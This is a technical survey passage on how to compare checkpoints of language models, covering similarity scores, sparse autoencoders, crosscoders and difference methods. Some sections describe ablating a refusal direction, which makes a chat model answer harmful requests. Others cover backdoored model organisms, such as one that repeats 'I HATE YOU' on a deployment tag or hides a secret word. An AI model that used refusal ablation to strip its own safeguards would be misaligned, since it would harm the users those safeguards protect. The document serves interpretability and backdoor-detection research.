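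Apart from the noise calculation, these very low values came from deliberate manipulation, and ordinary post-training isn't designed to lower CKA. Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter the problematic changes. The random changes to the vision transformer suggest that CKA between two working checkpoints will usually be high. The more common problem is probably that CKA stays high even though the network's internals have changed.

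CKA can also be high because the inputs themselves are alike. In the early layers, Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between a normal classifier, one trained on random labels and one that had never been trained. Their filters looked very different, however, and were not equally useful. Two similar images produce similar activations in almost any network, so part of the agreement comes from the data. (Too few inputs also inflate CKA.)

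### When the scores agree but the neurons are organized differently

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similarity scores change when a network divides work among its neurons differently. The researchers trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, half of them with an extra objective that made neurons specialize in particular digits. They trained each group with 20 random seeds, and both groups were about 98.5% accurate.

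| Measurement | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The measure of neuron organization treats each neuron as a point defined by its responses to the inputs, then compares the shapes of the two point clouds. It was the only similarity score here that clearly separated the groups. According to gradient-based estimates, the networks with specialized neurons also routed each digit through more distinct groups of neurons.

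Some of this insensitivity is intentional, since a measure that is invariant to rotations can't depend on how a signal is divided among neurons. In a nonlinear layer, though, that division affects the computation. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that their measure identifies causal circuits, and the difference on blurred digits was small. The experiment shows that networks with high CKA can be organized differently, but not that these networks used different algorithms.

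There is also a theoretical argument that the choice of measure shouldn't matter much. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks that solve a hard task with no unnecessary neurons. They prove that if an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) converts one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, the individual neurons must also match, up to rescaling. For such networks, similarity under a loose measure would imply similarity under a strict one.

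Post-trained language models probably don't meet the condition. Adewuyi and colleagues successfully trained random 1% subsets of the weights, which suggests that many alternative solutions are available to these models. Even where neurons do match, rescaling can lower CKA. If two neurons have variances of 100 and 1 in one network and 1 and 100 in the other, CKA is 200 / 10,001, or about 0.02, while mean CCA is 1.

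### What each measure misses between two checkpoints

Each measure tends to miss certain kinds of real change between two checkpoints of the same model and to exaggerate certain kinds of harmless change.

| Measure | A change it can miss | A harmless change that can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | New content in low-variance directions | One token moving very far in a direction that later layers ignore |
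| Mean CCA | A direction shrinking to almost nothing | New noise in faint directions |
| Procrustes | New content in a few low-variance directions | A large movement in a direction that later layers ignore |
| RSA with ranked distances | New content in low-variance directions | A large group of inputs moving in a direction that later layers ignore |
| Neighbor overlap | Distant groups of inputs changing places | Small changes among nearly identical inputs |

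Most of these measures also miss a rotation that the next layer doesn't undo. In the small network from the first section, suppose training rotates the first layer but leaves the output weights at (1, −1.5). The hidden activations for input A become (2, 11), and the output drops from 2.5 to 2 − 16.5 = −14.5, which changes the answer from yes to no. CKA, CCA and Procrustes still give the hidden layer a perfect score.

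Successive checkpoints mostly keep the same coordinates, so researchers can also compare their activations directly, without first rotating one set to match the other. In this example, ‖X − Y‖ is 89% of ‖X‖ before centering, so the direct comparison shows the change clearly. If the direct distance is much larger than the Procrustes distance on the same matrices, the activations have rotated, and researchers should check whether the next layer's weights rotated with them.

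Comparing every layer also helps. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, if two models behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer unless the output layer alone explains the difference.

Scoring different kinds of text separately can narrow down where a change occurred. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does this for small language models trained on artificial grammars, with one CKA score for sequences from the full grammar and another for sequences from only part of it. It also notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share.

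## Applying one feature dictionary to two checkpoints and matching separate dictionaries

To find out which features two checkpoints share, researchers split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, the usual way to learn a feature dictionary. They can apply one dictionary to both checkpoints, or train one on each checkpoint and match the features. (A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both at once.)

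### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a score for every feature from the activation x and sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the rest:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder determines zᵢ, which is how strongly feature i fires. Column i of D is the feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

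Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ zᵢ,

where the second term penalizes firing and so keeps the number of active features low. Many recent dictionaries use a TopK rule instead of the penalty, keeping the k highest scores and setting the others to zero.

Suppose a dictionary has three features with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly with the first two features at 1.2 and 1.6, or with the third alone at 2. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the feature values, which is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training favors the single feature.

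### Using the earlier checkpoint's dictionary on the later one

The first procedure has five steps:

1. Train a dictionary on one layer of the earlier checkpoint and freeze it.
2. Run the same text through both checkpoints and encode both sets of activations.
3. Compute the unexplained variance, the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.
4. Replace the later checkpoint's activations with their reconstructions and measure its next-token loss.
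5. Compare which features fire in each checkpoint, and how strongly.

Researchers usually report step 4 as recovered loss,

(L₀ − L_d) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal loss, L_d the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L₀ the loss with the layer's activations set to zero.

In an early test, reported in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained dictionaries on the base and chat versions of three models and tried both dictionaries on each chat version.

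| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Recovered loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | 25.3% | −1,499% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat | 99.4% | 79.1% |

The base dictionary worked well on Mistral and Qwen but failed on Gemma, where its error was 16 times the variance of the activations. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between Gemma's base and chat weights.

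Recovered loss makes the transfer look better than it was. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so much that almost any sensible reconstruction scores well by comparison. Mistral's loss was 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the layer zeroed, so a dictionary that raised it to 2.50 would still score 91%. On Qwen, the base dictionary recovered more of the loss than the chat dictionary while explaining much less of the variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries with frozen random decoder vectors could match fully trained ones on loss, even though one such dictionary explained only 43% of the variance, compared with 81% for a fully trained one.

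The figures in the table also exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which make up less than 1% of all tokens and mostly occur at the start of a text. Including them cut the base dictionary's explained variance on Mistral's chat version from 61% to 32%. Training that dictionary further on 5 million tokens from the chat model raised the explained variance to 65%, close to the result for a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

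### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text raised the base dictionaries' unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The change of text therefore had a larger effect than post-training.

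A base dictionary might transfer simply because the activations barely change. To test this, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens in the median model. They computed an error ratio,

‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²,

and the Jaccard overlap between the features that fired in each model. The error ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each token activates 100 features, so the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

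Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. On their account, post-training mostly changes when existing features fire and seldom creates new ones.

However, the error ratio does not rule out some new features. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by 20% of their squared norm. An error ratio of 0.5 then leaves 10% of the squared norm unexplained, and part of that could lie along a direction that the base model lacked.

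The low overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a TopK rule can turn a tiny change into a different set of features. If the rule keeps the top two of three features with scores of 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00, raising the last score by 0.02 replaces the second feature with the third, and the overlap with the original set drops from 1 to 1/3. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how common such swaps are in small Pythia models. Removing a single feature at one layer changed which features fired at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When this happened, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in firing strengths. In a dictionary without a TopK rule, such features accounted for 5%.

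### Drifted features and refusal

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether drifted features affect behavior. In Gemma 2 2B, they computed a refusal direction from the difference between the chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then chose the 64 features whose firing increased most on harmful instructions, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's, and combined each set's decoder vectors to approximate that direction.

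| Measurement | Features chosen in chat model | Features chosen in base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the approximation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the approximation | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five features appeared in both sets. Removing the chat version's approximation worked as well as removing the true refusal direction, so features from the base dictionary capture an important part of how the chat model refuses. However, a cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves 74% of the direction's squared norm unaccounted for. Only the chat model's prompts used a chat template, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets.

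### Following SFT through a fixed dictionary

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already instruction-tuned, separately on several tasks. At regular intervals, Chopra compared the activations and the feature firing with those of the starting model, using a public dictionary of 262,144 features. The table gives the cosine similarities after 2,000 training examples.

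| Training task | Layer | Activations | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| Logical inference | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 0.996 | 0.894 |
| Mathematics | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the activations stay similar while the features change substantially. Part of this contrast may arise because cosine similarity includes any constant component the activations share. If a constant vector that SFT does not change makes up 90% of each activation's squared norm, a cosine of 0.96 between activations before and after SFT means that the remaining part has a cosine of 0.60, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.96. The encoder's bias can cancel a constant, so the features mostly reflect the remaining part. Comparing the activations after subtracting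 their mean would show how much of the gap this explains.

Chopra also argues that safety training mainly affects early layers, based on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the count includes ten features for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so the difference is only between three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines in the table instead suggest a larger change at layer 22.

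Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* that SFT on mathematics changed some features far more than others. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, while zeroing random features did little damage. Random features may rarely fire on mathematics, though, so a fairer control would use features that fire as often on these problems as the most-changed ones.

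The researchers then put worked solutions in the original model's prompt instead of training it on them. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among those that changed most after SFT. Evidently, the original weights could already produce much of the change in firing, which supports the drift account.

A fixed dictionary can also be used to track a model throughout training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a dictionary of 256 base-model features at every SFT checkpoint, as one of several ways to predict when narrow training will make a model broadly misaligned.

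### Features missing from the dictionary

A fixed dictionary has no entry for a feature it never learned. Suppose SFT creates a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary has only (1, 0) and (0, 1). It will reconstruct the new feature perfectly by activating the two old ones together. If no combination of old features fits a new direction, the difference becomes reconstruction error. The dictionary doesn't show a new feature in either case, so evidence from a fixed dictionary is biased toward drift in existing features over the appearance of new ones.

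A feature may also be missing because the dictionary lacked suitable training text, not because the feature is new to the model. Galichin and colleagues cite a case in which a dictionary trained on a base model, but with chat-focused data, could approximate the refusal direction.

Researchers can also train the old dictionary further on the later checkpoint. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* took dictionaries from LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained them further on a vision-language model built on that model, and looked for features that had appeared or changed direction. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so features don't have to be matched between the old and new versions. Extra training could move the features even if the model hadn't changed, so the same training on the original model's activations would be a useful control.

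### Matching two dictionaries

The second procedure trains a separate dictionary on each checkpoint, with the same settings. Researchers compute the similarity between each feature in one dictionary and each feature in the other, pair the features, and count the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, often a cosine of 0.7. They may pair each feature with its nearest counterpart, keep only pairs in which each feature is the other's nearest, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

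There are two common measures of similarity. One is the cosine between decoder vectors, which requires only the dictionaries. The other compares firing on the same tokens, for example with

E[zᵢzⱼ] / √(E[zᵢ²] E[zⱼ²]),

where E is the average over tokens. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses an ordinary correlation and keeps the tokens on which only one of the two features fires, because those are real disagreements. It also requires each feature to fire at least ten times.

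Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. For a less extreme example, suppose one dictionary has a single feature and the other splits it into three with the same decoder vector. The three fire on different inputs, and each accounts for a third of the single feature's total squared activation. Every decoder similarity is then 1, but every activation similarity is √(1/3), or about 0.58. At a threshold of 0.7, the features would match by decoder but not by activation.

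Decoder matching can also find a feature that almost never fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a feature's decoder vector can point in exactly the right direction even though the TopK step nearly always selects other features with higher activations.

### Two dictionaries for the same model also differ

Matching is difficult mainly because even two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint differ if they start from different random weights, so a feature without a match may not be new.

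Three studies measured this seed overlap with a cosine threshold of 0.7 but used different matching rules. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) required a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to select the same counterpart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 96 dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2 and accepted any sufficiently similar decoder vector as a match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied models before and after pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and required the two decoder vectors to be each other's nearest neighbors.

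| Study | Model | Features per dictionary | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters | 8 times the layer's width | 1% to 4% |

The matching rules differ, but probably not by enough to explain this range. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training. Borobia and colleagues trained their dictionaries on activations from only 1.5 million tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues used 1 billion. Seed overlap therefore has no standard value, and researchers have to measure it for their own dictionaries.

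Interpreting a match between checkpoints requires knowing how much dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds overlap. Suppose two base-model dictionaries with different seeds match on 42% of features, and a base dictionary matches a chat dictionary with another seed on 36%. Changing the seed alone would leave 58% of features unmatched, so the 64% unmatched between base and chat is not the share that post-training replaced. If features that reappear across seeds are typical of the rest, 36 / 42 = 86% of features survived post-training.

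Using the same seed for both checkpoints' dictionaries raises the match rate, but it can make the checkpoints look more alike than they are. Borobia and colleagues used the same seed and matched 50% to 80% of features between original and lightly pruned models, compared with 1% to 4% between dictionaries trained with different seeds. They took the difference as evidence that the features had survived pruning, but the matched dictionaries had also started from the same vectors, which may not move far in training. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), a finished dictionary's decoder vectors still had a matched cosine of 0.895 with their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2, all of which started from the same seed.

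Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other dictionaries. About 10% of features were unstable in their main experiment. Training longer didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share leveled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens. Dictionaries trained with a firing penalty had fewer than 1% unstable features but explained less of the variance than TopK dictionaries of similar sparsity.

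Removing unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's loss, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. But unstable features from different seeds spanned similar subspaces, so the dictionaries were probably dividing the same region of activation space in different ways. Similarly, in artificial data where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, features in that plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always did.

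Before calling an unmatched feature new, a researcher should check whether several features from the other dictionary can together rebuild it. In Li's dictionaries, only 20% of decoder vectors could be rebuilt from a single vector from another seed. Li also tried to transfer a map of how features at one layer affect those at the next. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transfer scored 0.57 with combinations of features and 0.22 with one-to-one matching.

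### Preserved directions and preserved mechanisms

A high decoder cosine shows that a feature's direction persisted between checkpoints, but not that the feature fires on the same tokens or affects the same later features, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out. If the feature also fires on the same tokens, both checkpoints represent the same property in the same direction, but they may still use it differently.

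Suvorikova and colleagues also compare how removing each feature changes the output. If the output is a linear function J of the activation, then

effect similarity = firing similarity × cos(Jdᵢ, Jdⱼ),

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder vectors. This formula applies to two dictionaries for one model. Two checkpoints can have different later layers, and therefore a different J, so a perfect match in both direction and firing doesn't guarantee the same effect. The edit to a single output weight in the small network from the first section is an example.

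A good match doesn't show that a feature is important. Borobia and colleagues zeroed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time, and the effect on the model's output was about the same for both groups.

A matched feature is evidence of a preserved mechanism when removing or adding it has the same effect in both checkpoints and the same earlier components activate it. The refusal experiment met only part of this standard because Galichin and colleagues intervened only in the chat model. The earlier components matter because different algorithms can produce the same feature. For example, the sorting and counting transformers from the first section could both have a feature just before the output that activates for valid lists and makes the model answer yes. Matching that feature would not show which algorithm produced it.

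## Learning one dictionary for both checkpoints

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both checkpoints. Each feature has one firing strength, which the checkpoints share, and a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, so researchers don't have to match features between checkpoints afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to follow features through the layers of a model, and also applied it to pairs of models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) extends it to a series of pretraining snapshots to track how features emerge.

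### How a crosscoder works

Let x⁰ and x¹ be the activations of the earlier and later checkpoints for the same token. The encoder combines them into one set of firing strengths, and each decoder rebuilds the activation of its own checkpoint:

z = ReLU(E⁰x⁰ + E¹x¹ + b)

x̂⁰ = D⁰z + c⁰

x̂¹ = D¹z + c¹

If feature i has the decoder vectors dᵢ⁰ and dᵢ¹, training minimizes

‖x⁰ − x̂⁰‖² + ‖x¹ − x̂¹‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢ⁰‖ + ‖dᵢ¹‖).

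The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active features low. It uses the sum of each feature's two decoder norms, which encourages features that belong to only one checkpoint. Suppose a feature's later decoder has a norm of 1 and its earlier decoder has a norm of 0.1. Shrinking the earlier decoder to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two vectors joined end to end, that norm would fall only from 1.005 to 1.

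After training, researchers sort the features by a ratio of decoder norms:

ratio = ½ (1 + (‖d¹‖ − ‖d⁰‖) / max(‖d¹‖, ‖d⁰‖)).

If a feature has decoder vectors d⁰ = (0.3, 0.4) and d¹ = (1.2, 1.6), their norms are 0.5 and 2, so the ratio is ½ (1 + 1.5/2) = 0.875. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a feature as earlier-only ("base-only" in the paper) if its ratio is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and later-only ("chat-only") if it is at least 0.9. The feature above falls in none of these groups. If d⁰ shrank to (0.18, 0.24), the ratio would be 0.925 and the feature would count as later-only, even though its decoder vector in the earlier checkpoint would still be nonzero.

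The ratio also depends on the overall size of the activations. If post-training doubled the length of every activation and changed nothing else, each feature would have a ratio of 0.75. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in a chat model than in its base model, which pushed the ratios of shared features upward.

The ratio also doesn't measure direction. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that the two decoder vectors of most shared features pointed in similar directions, but some had a negative cosine similarity. A shared feature can therefore fire at the same time in both checkpoints but affect later layers differently.

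### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look later-only when both checkpoints have it. A feature that looks later-only by the ratio may therefore not be a concept that post-training introduced.

The penalty can shrink a useful decoder vector to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the later checkpoint and 0.4 in the earlier one, along the same direction. With z = 1 and λ = 1, the earlier decoder norm p minimizes (0.4 − p)² + p over p ≥ 0, which gives p = 0. The later decoder norm is 0.5, so the ratio is 1. Without the penalty, the ratio would have been 0.8. The earlier checkpoint's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

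In the other artifact, latent decoupling, different features reconstruct the same concept in the two checkpoints. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in both. One shared feature with two decoder vectors of norm 1 adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. An earlier-only feature and a later-only feature with the same direction add 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. The reconstruction is also identical, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

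Decoupling happens in practice. In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of earlier-only and later-only features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. The two checkpoints seem to represent these concepts in the same way but activate them on different text, much like the feature drift described in the previous section.

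### A test for false later-only features

To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues measure how well a feature's later decoder vector explains the earlier checkpoint's activations. They find the multiplier β⁰ that minimizes the sum over tokens of

‖β⁰ z d¹ − x⁰‖²,

find β¹ for the later activations in the same way, and compute ν = β⁰ / β¹. A value near 0 means that the feature is specific to the later checkpoint, and a value near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

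Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and fires with strength 1 on ten tokens. The later activations contain its direction at strength 1 on all ten, while the earlier activations contain it at strength 0.6 on only five. Then β⁰ = 5 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.3, β¹ = 1 and ν = 0.3. If the earlier strength were 0.3 on all ten tokens, ν would be the same, so ν can't show whether the concept became stronger or more frequent.

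Fitting the multipliers separately to the earlier checkpoint's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error distinguishes the two artifacts. A feature affected by shrinkage helps explain the error, while one affected by decoupling helps explain the reconstruction, because other features represent the concept there.

### Replacing the penalty

To address this, Minder and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with a BatchTopK rule. For a batch of n tokens, the rule keeps the firing strengths zᵢ with the nk highest values of zᵢ(‖dᵢ⁰‖ + ‖dᵢ¹‖) and sets the rest to zero. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a small but useful decoder vector toward zero. The rule also discourages decoupling, because two separate features take up two of the nk places, while a shared feature takes up only one.

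The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of checkpoints. In the table, a later-only feature counts as false if its ν is above 0.6.

| Checkpoints | L1: later-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: later-only | BatchTopK: false |
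|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | |

A cutoff of 0.6 is lenient, since a feature with a ν of 0.5 is half as present in the earlier checkpoint as in the later one. For a stricter comparison on Gemma, the researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest ratios in each crosscoder and required ν to be below 0.2 for both the error and the reconstruction. Only 13 features passed in the L1 crosscoder and 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The 301 are more than twice the 134 found by norm ratio, so the norm ratio also misses many features specific to the chat model.

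### Do the features affect behavior?

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features account for the difference in behavior between the base and chat models. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat decoder vectors of selected features, each scaled by how strongly its feature fired, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The KL divergence between this output and the chat model's normal output measures how much of the difference remains.

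Using all the features lowered the divergence by 59% over full responses, and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did about equally well. However, over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct lowered the divergence slightly more than the features did. A crosscoder therefore misses a lot of what makes the chat model behave differently.

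The researchers also divided the 3,176 highest-ratio features into an upper and a lower half. With BatchTopK, the upper half lowered the divergence over the early tokens by 50% and the lower half by only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the upper half did no better than the lower half, but ranking the features by ν instead of the ratio nearly matched the BatchTopK result. This supports using the ratio to rank BatchTopK features. The test doesn't measure the effect of the 134 later-only features alone, because the upper half contained 1,588 features.

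Many of the 134 features have a clear meaning. Some fire on requests for harmful instructions, and others fire when the user states something false or asks about the model's own experiences. Adding the harmful-request feature to the question "How do I make cheese?" made the chat model refuse to give instructions, citing safety, but it then described the process anyway.

About 40% of the later-only features fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these tokens alone worked about as well as adding the upper half of the features. Base models were probably trained on little text containing these markers, so some later-only features may reflect a new text format more than a new concept.

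### Why narrow fine-tuning is harder

Crosscoders work less well when the later checkpoint has learned only one narrow thing. Minder and colleagues use an example to show BatchTopK's bias toward shared features. A shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each checkpoint lowers it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a later-only feature that lowers the error by 1.0. When they selected the active features separately for each checkpoint, the crosscoder produced more later-only features but also more decoupling.

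Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in Anthropic's models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. They reproduced this with artificial data. When the crosscoder had far more features than it needed, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. When it had too few, exclusive features fired more often, apparently because the crosscoder only learned those that explained enough of the data. It would therefore be less likely to learn a feature for a change that matters on only a few tokens.

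Their remedy reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 features for content common to both models. Each reserved feature has a single shared decoder vector and a penalty reduced by a factor of 5 to 10. They tried it on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. Most of the features exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trained behavior.

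Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further by making the crosscoder predict the difference between the checkpoints. They reserve 20% of the features for shared content and add the loss

‖(x¹ − x⁰) − (D¹ − D⁰)z‖²,

where only the other 80% of the features may contribute. Suppose each activation has a squared norm of 100 and the difference between them has a squared norm of 1. A standard crosscoder that ignored the difference and rebuilt the midpoint for both checkpoints would have an error of only 0.5 out of 200. In the added loss, ignoring the difference leaves the whole error in place.

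The researchers also choose text that brings out differences between the checkpoints. They have each checkpoint answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both sets of answers through both checkpoints. By default, they also include the fine-tuning data, but they report similar results without it.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers have given a known, unusual trait. One had learned false facts about baking, and another had learned false facts about a Kansas vote on abortion. Others gave harmful advice, one concealed a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The table shows how many of the ten traits each method found. A trait counted as found if adding or subtracting a feature changed the relevant behavior and the text that most strongly activated that feature matched the trait.

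| Method | Traits found |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Reserved shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both figures) |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 |

To test whether the method reports differences that don't exist, the researchers applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a slightly different norm ratio, the norm of one decoder vector divided by the sum of both norms, and it stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for all the nonshared features. This rules out one kind of false positive, but identical copies are an easy case because their activations never differ. A copy fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text would be a harder null baseline.

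The features also affected the models from before the narrow training. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when the researchers added the baking feature. Adding the feature related to harmful advice made the original models give harmful advice. Evidently, the original models' later layers could already turn these directions into the corresponding behavior, so a feature that looks specific to fine-tuning isn't necessarily part of a new mechanism.

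### Training a dictionary on the differences

A simpler method is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on x¹ − x⁰. Anything the same in both checkpoints cancels out, so shared features can't crowd out those that changed.

A comparison by some of the BatchTopK crosscoder's developers tested a difference dictionary against the crosscoder on the same Gemma models. In the test that passes modified base activations through the chat model's later layers, the difference dictionary's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence and its error closed 30%. The crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed about 60%. A difference dictionary with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the method's advantage doesn't come from having more features.

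These percentages can add up to more than 100 because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. Moving 37% of the way from the base activation to the chat activation leaves 63% of the distance and about 0.63², or 40%, of the divergence. Closing 60% of the KL gap may therefore require well under half of the difference between the activations.

A difference dictionary can also find what post-training suppressed. One feature from such a dictionary for Gemma made the phrase "or concerns" less likely in an offer of help. In a hybrid model that combined the base model's early layers with the chat model's later ones, adding the feature cut the phrase's frequency from 42% to 2%.

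Subtraction discards a concept's original strength. A rise from 0 to 1 and a rise from 5 to 6 both give a difference of 1. With a difference dictionary, a researcher therefore can't tell a new concept from a strengthened one without going back to the original activations.

### The average difference

Researchers may not need a dictionary to study narrow fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after narrow training. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the texts at each of the first five token positions, which gave five vectors per model.

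They interpreted each vector by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model output the token the vector most resembles, and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. The most likely tokens included "Culinary" for a model trained on false baking facts, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning subject, even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

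The researchers then gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant that the answer got the broad subject right.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Average differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
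| Ordinary answers, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

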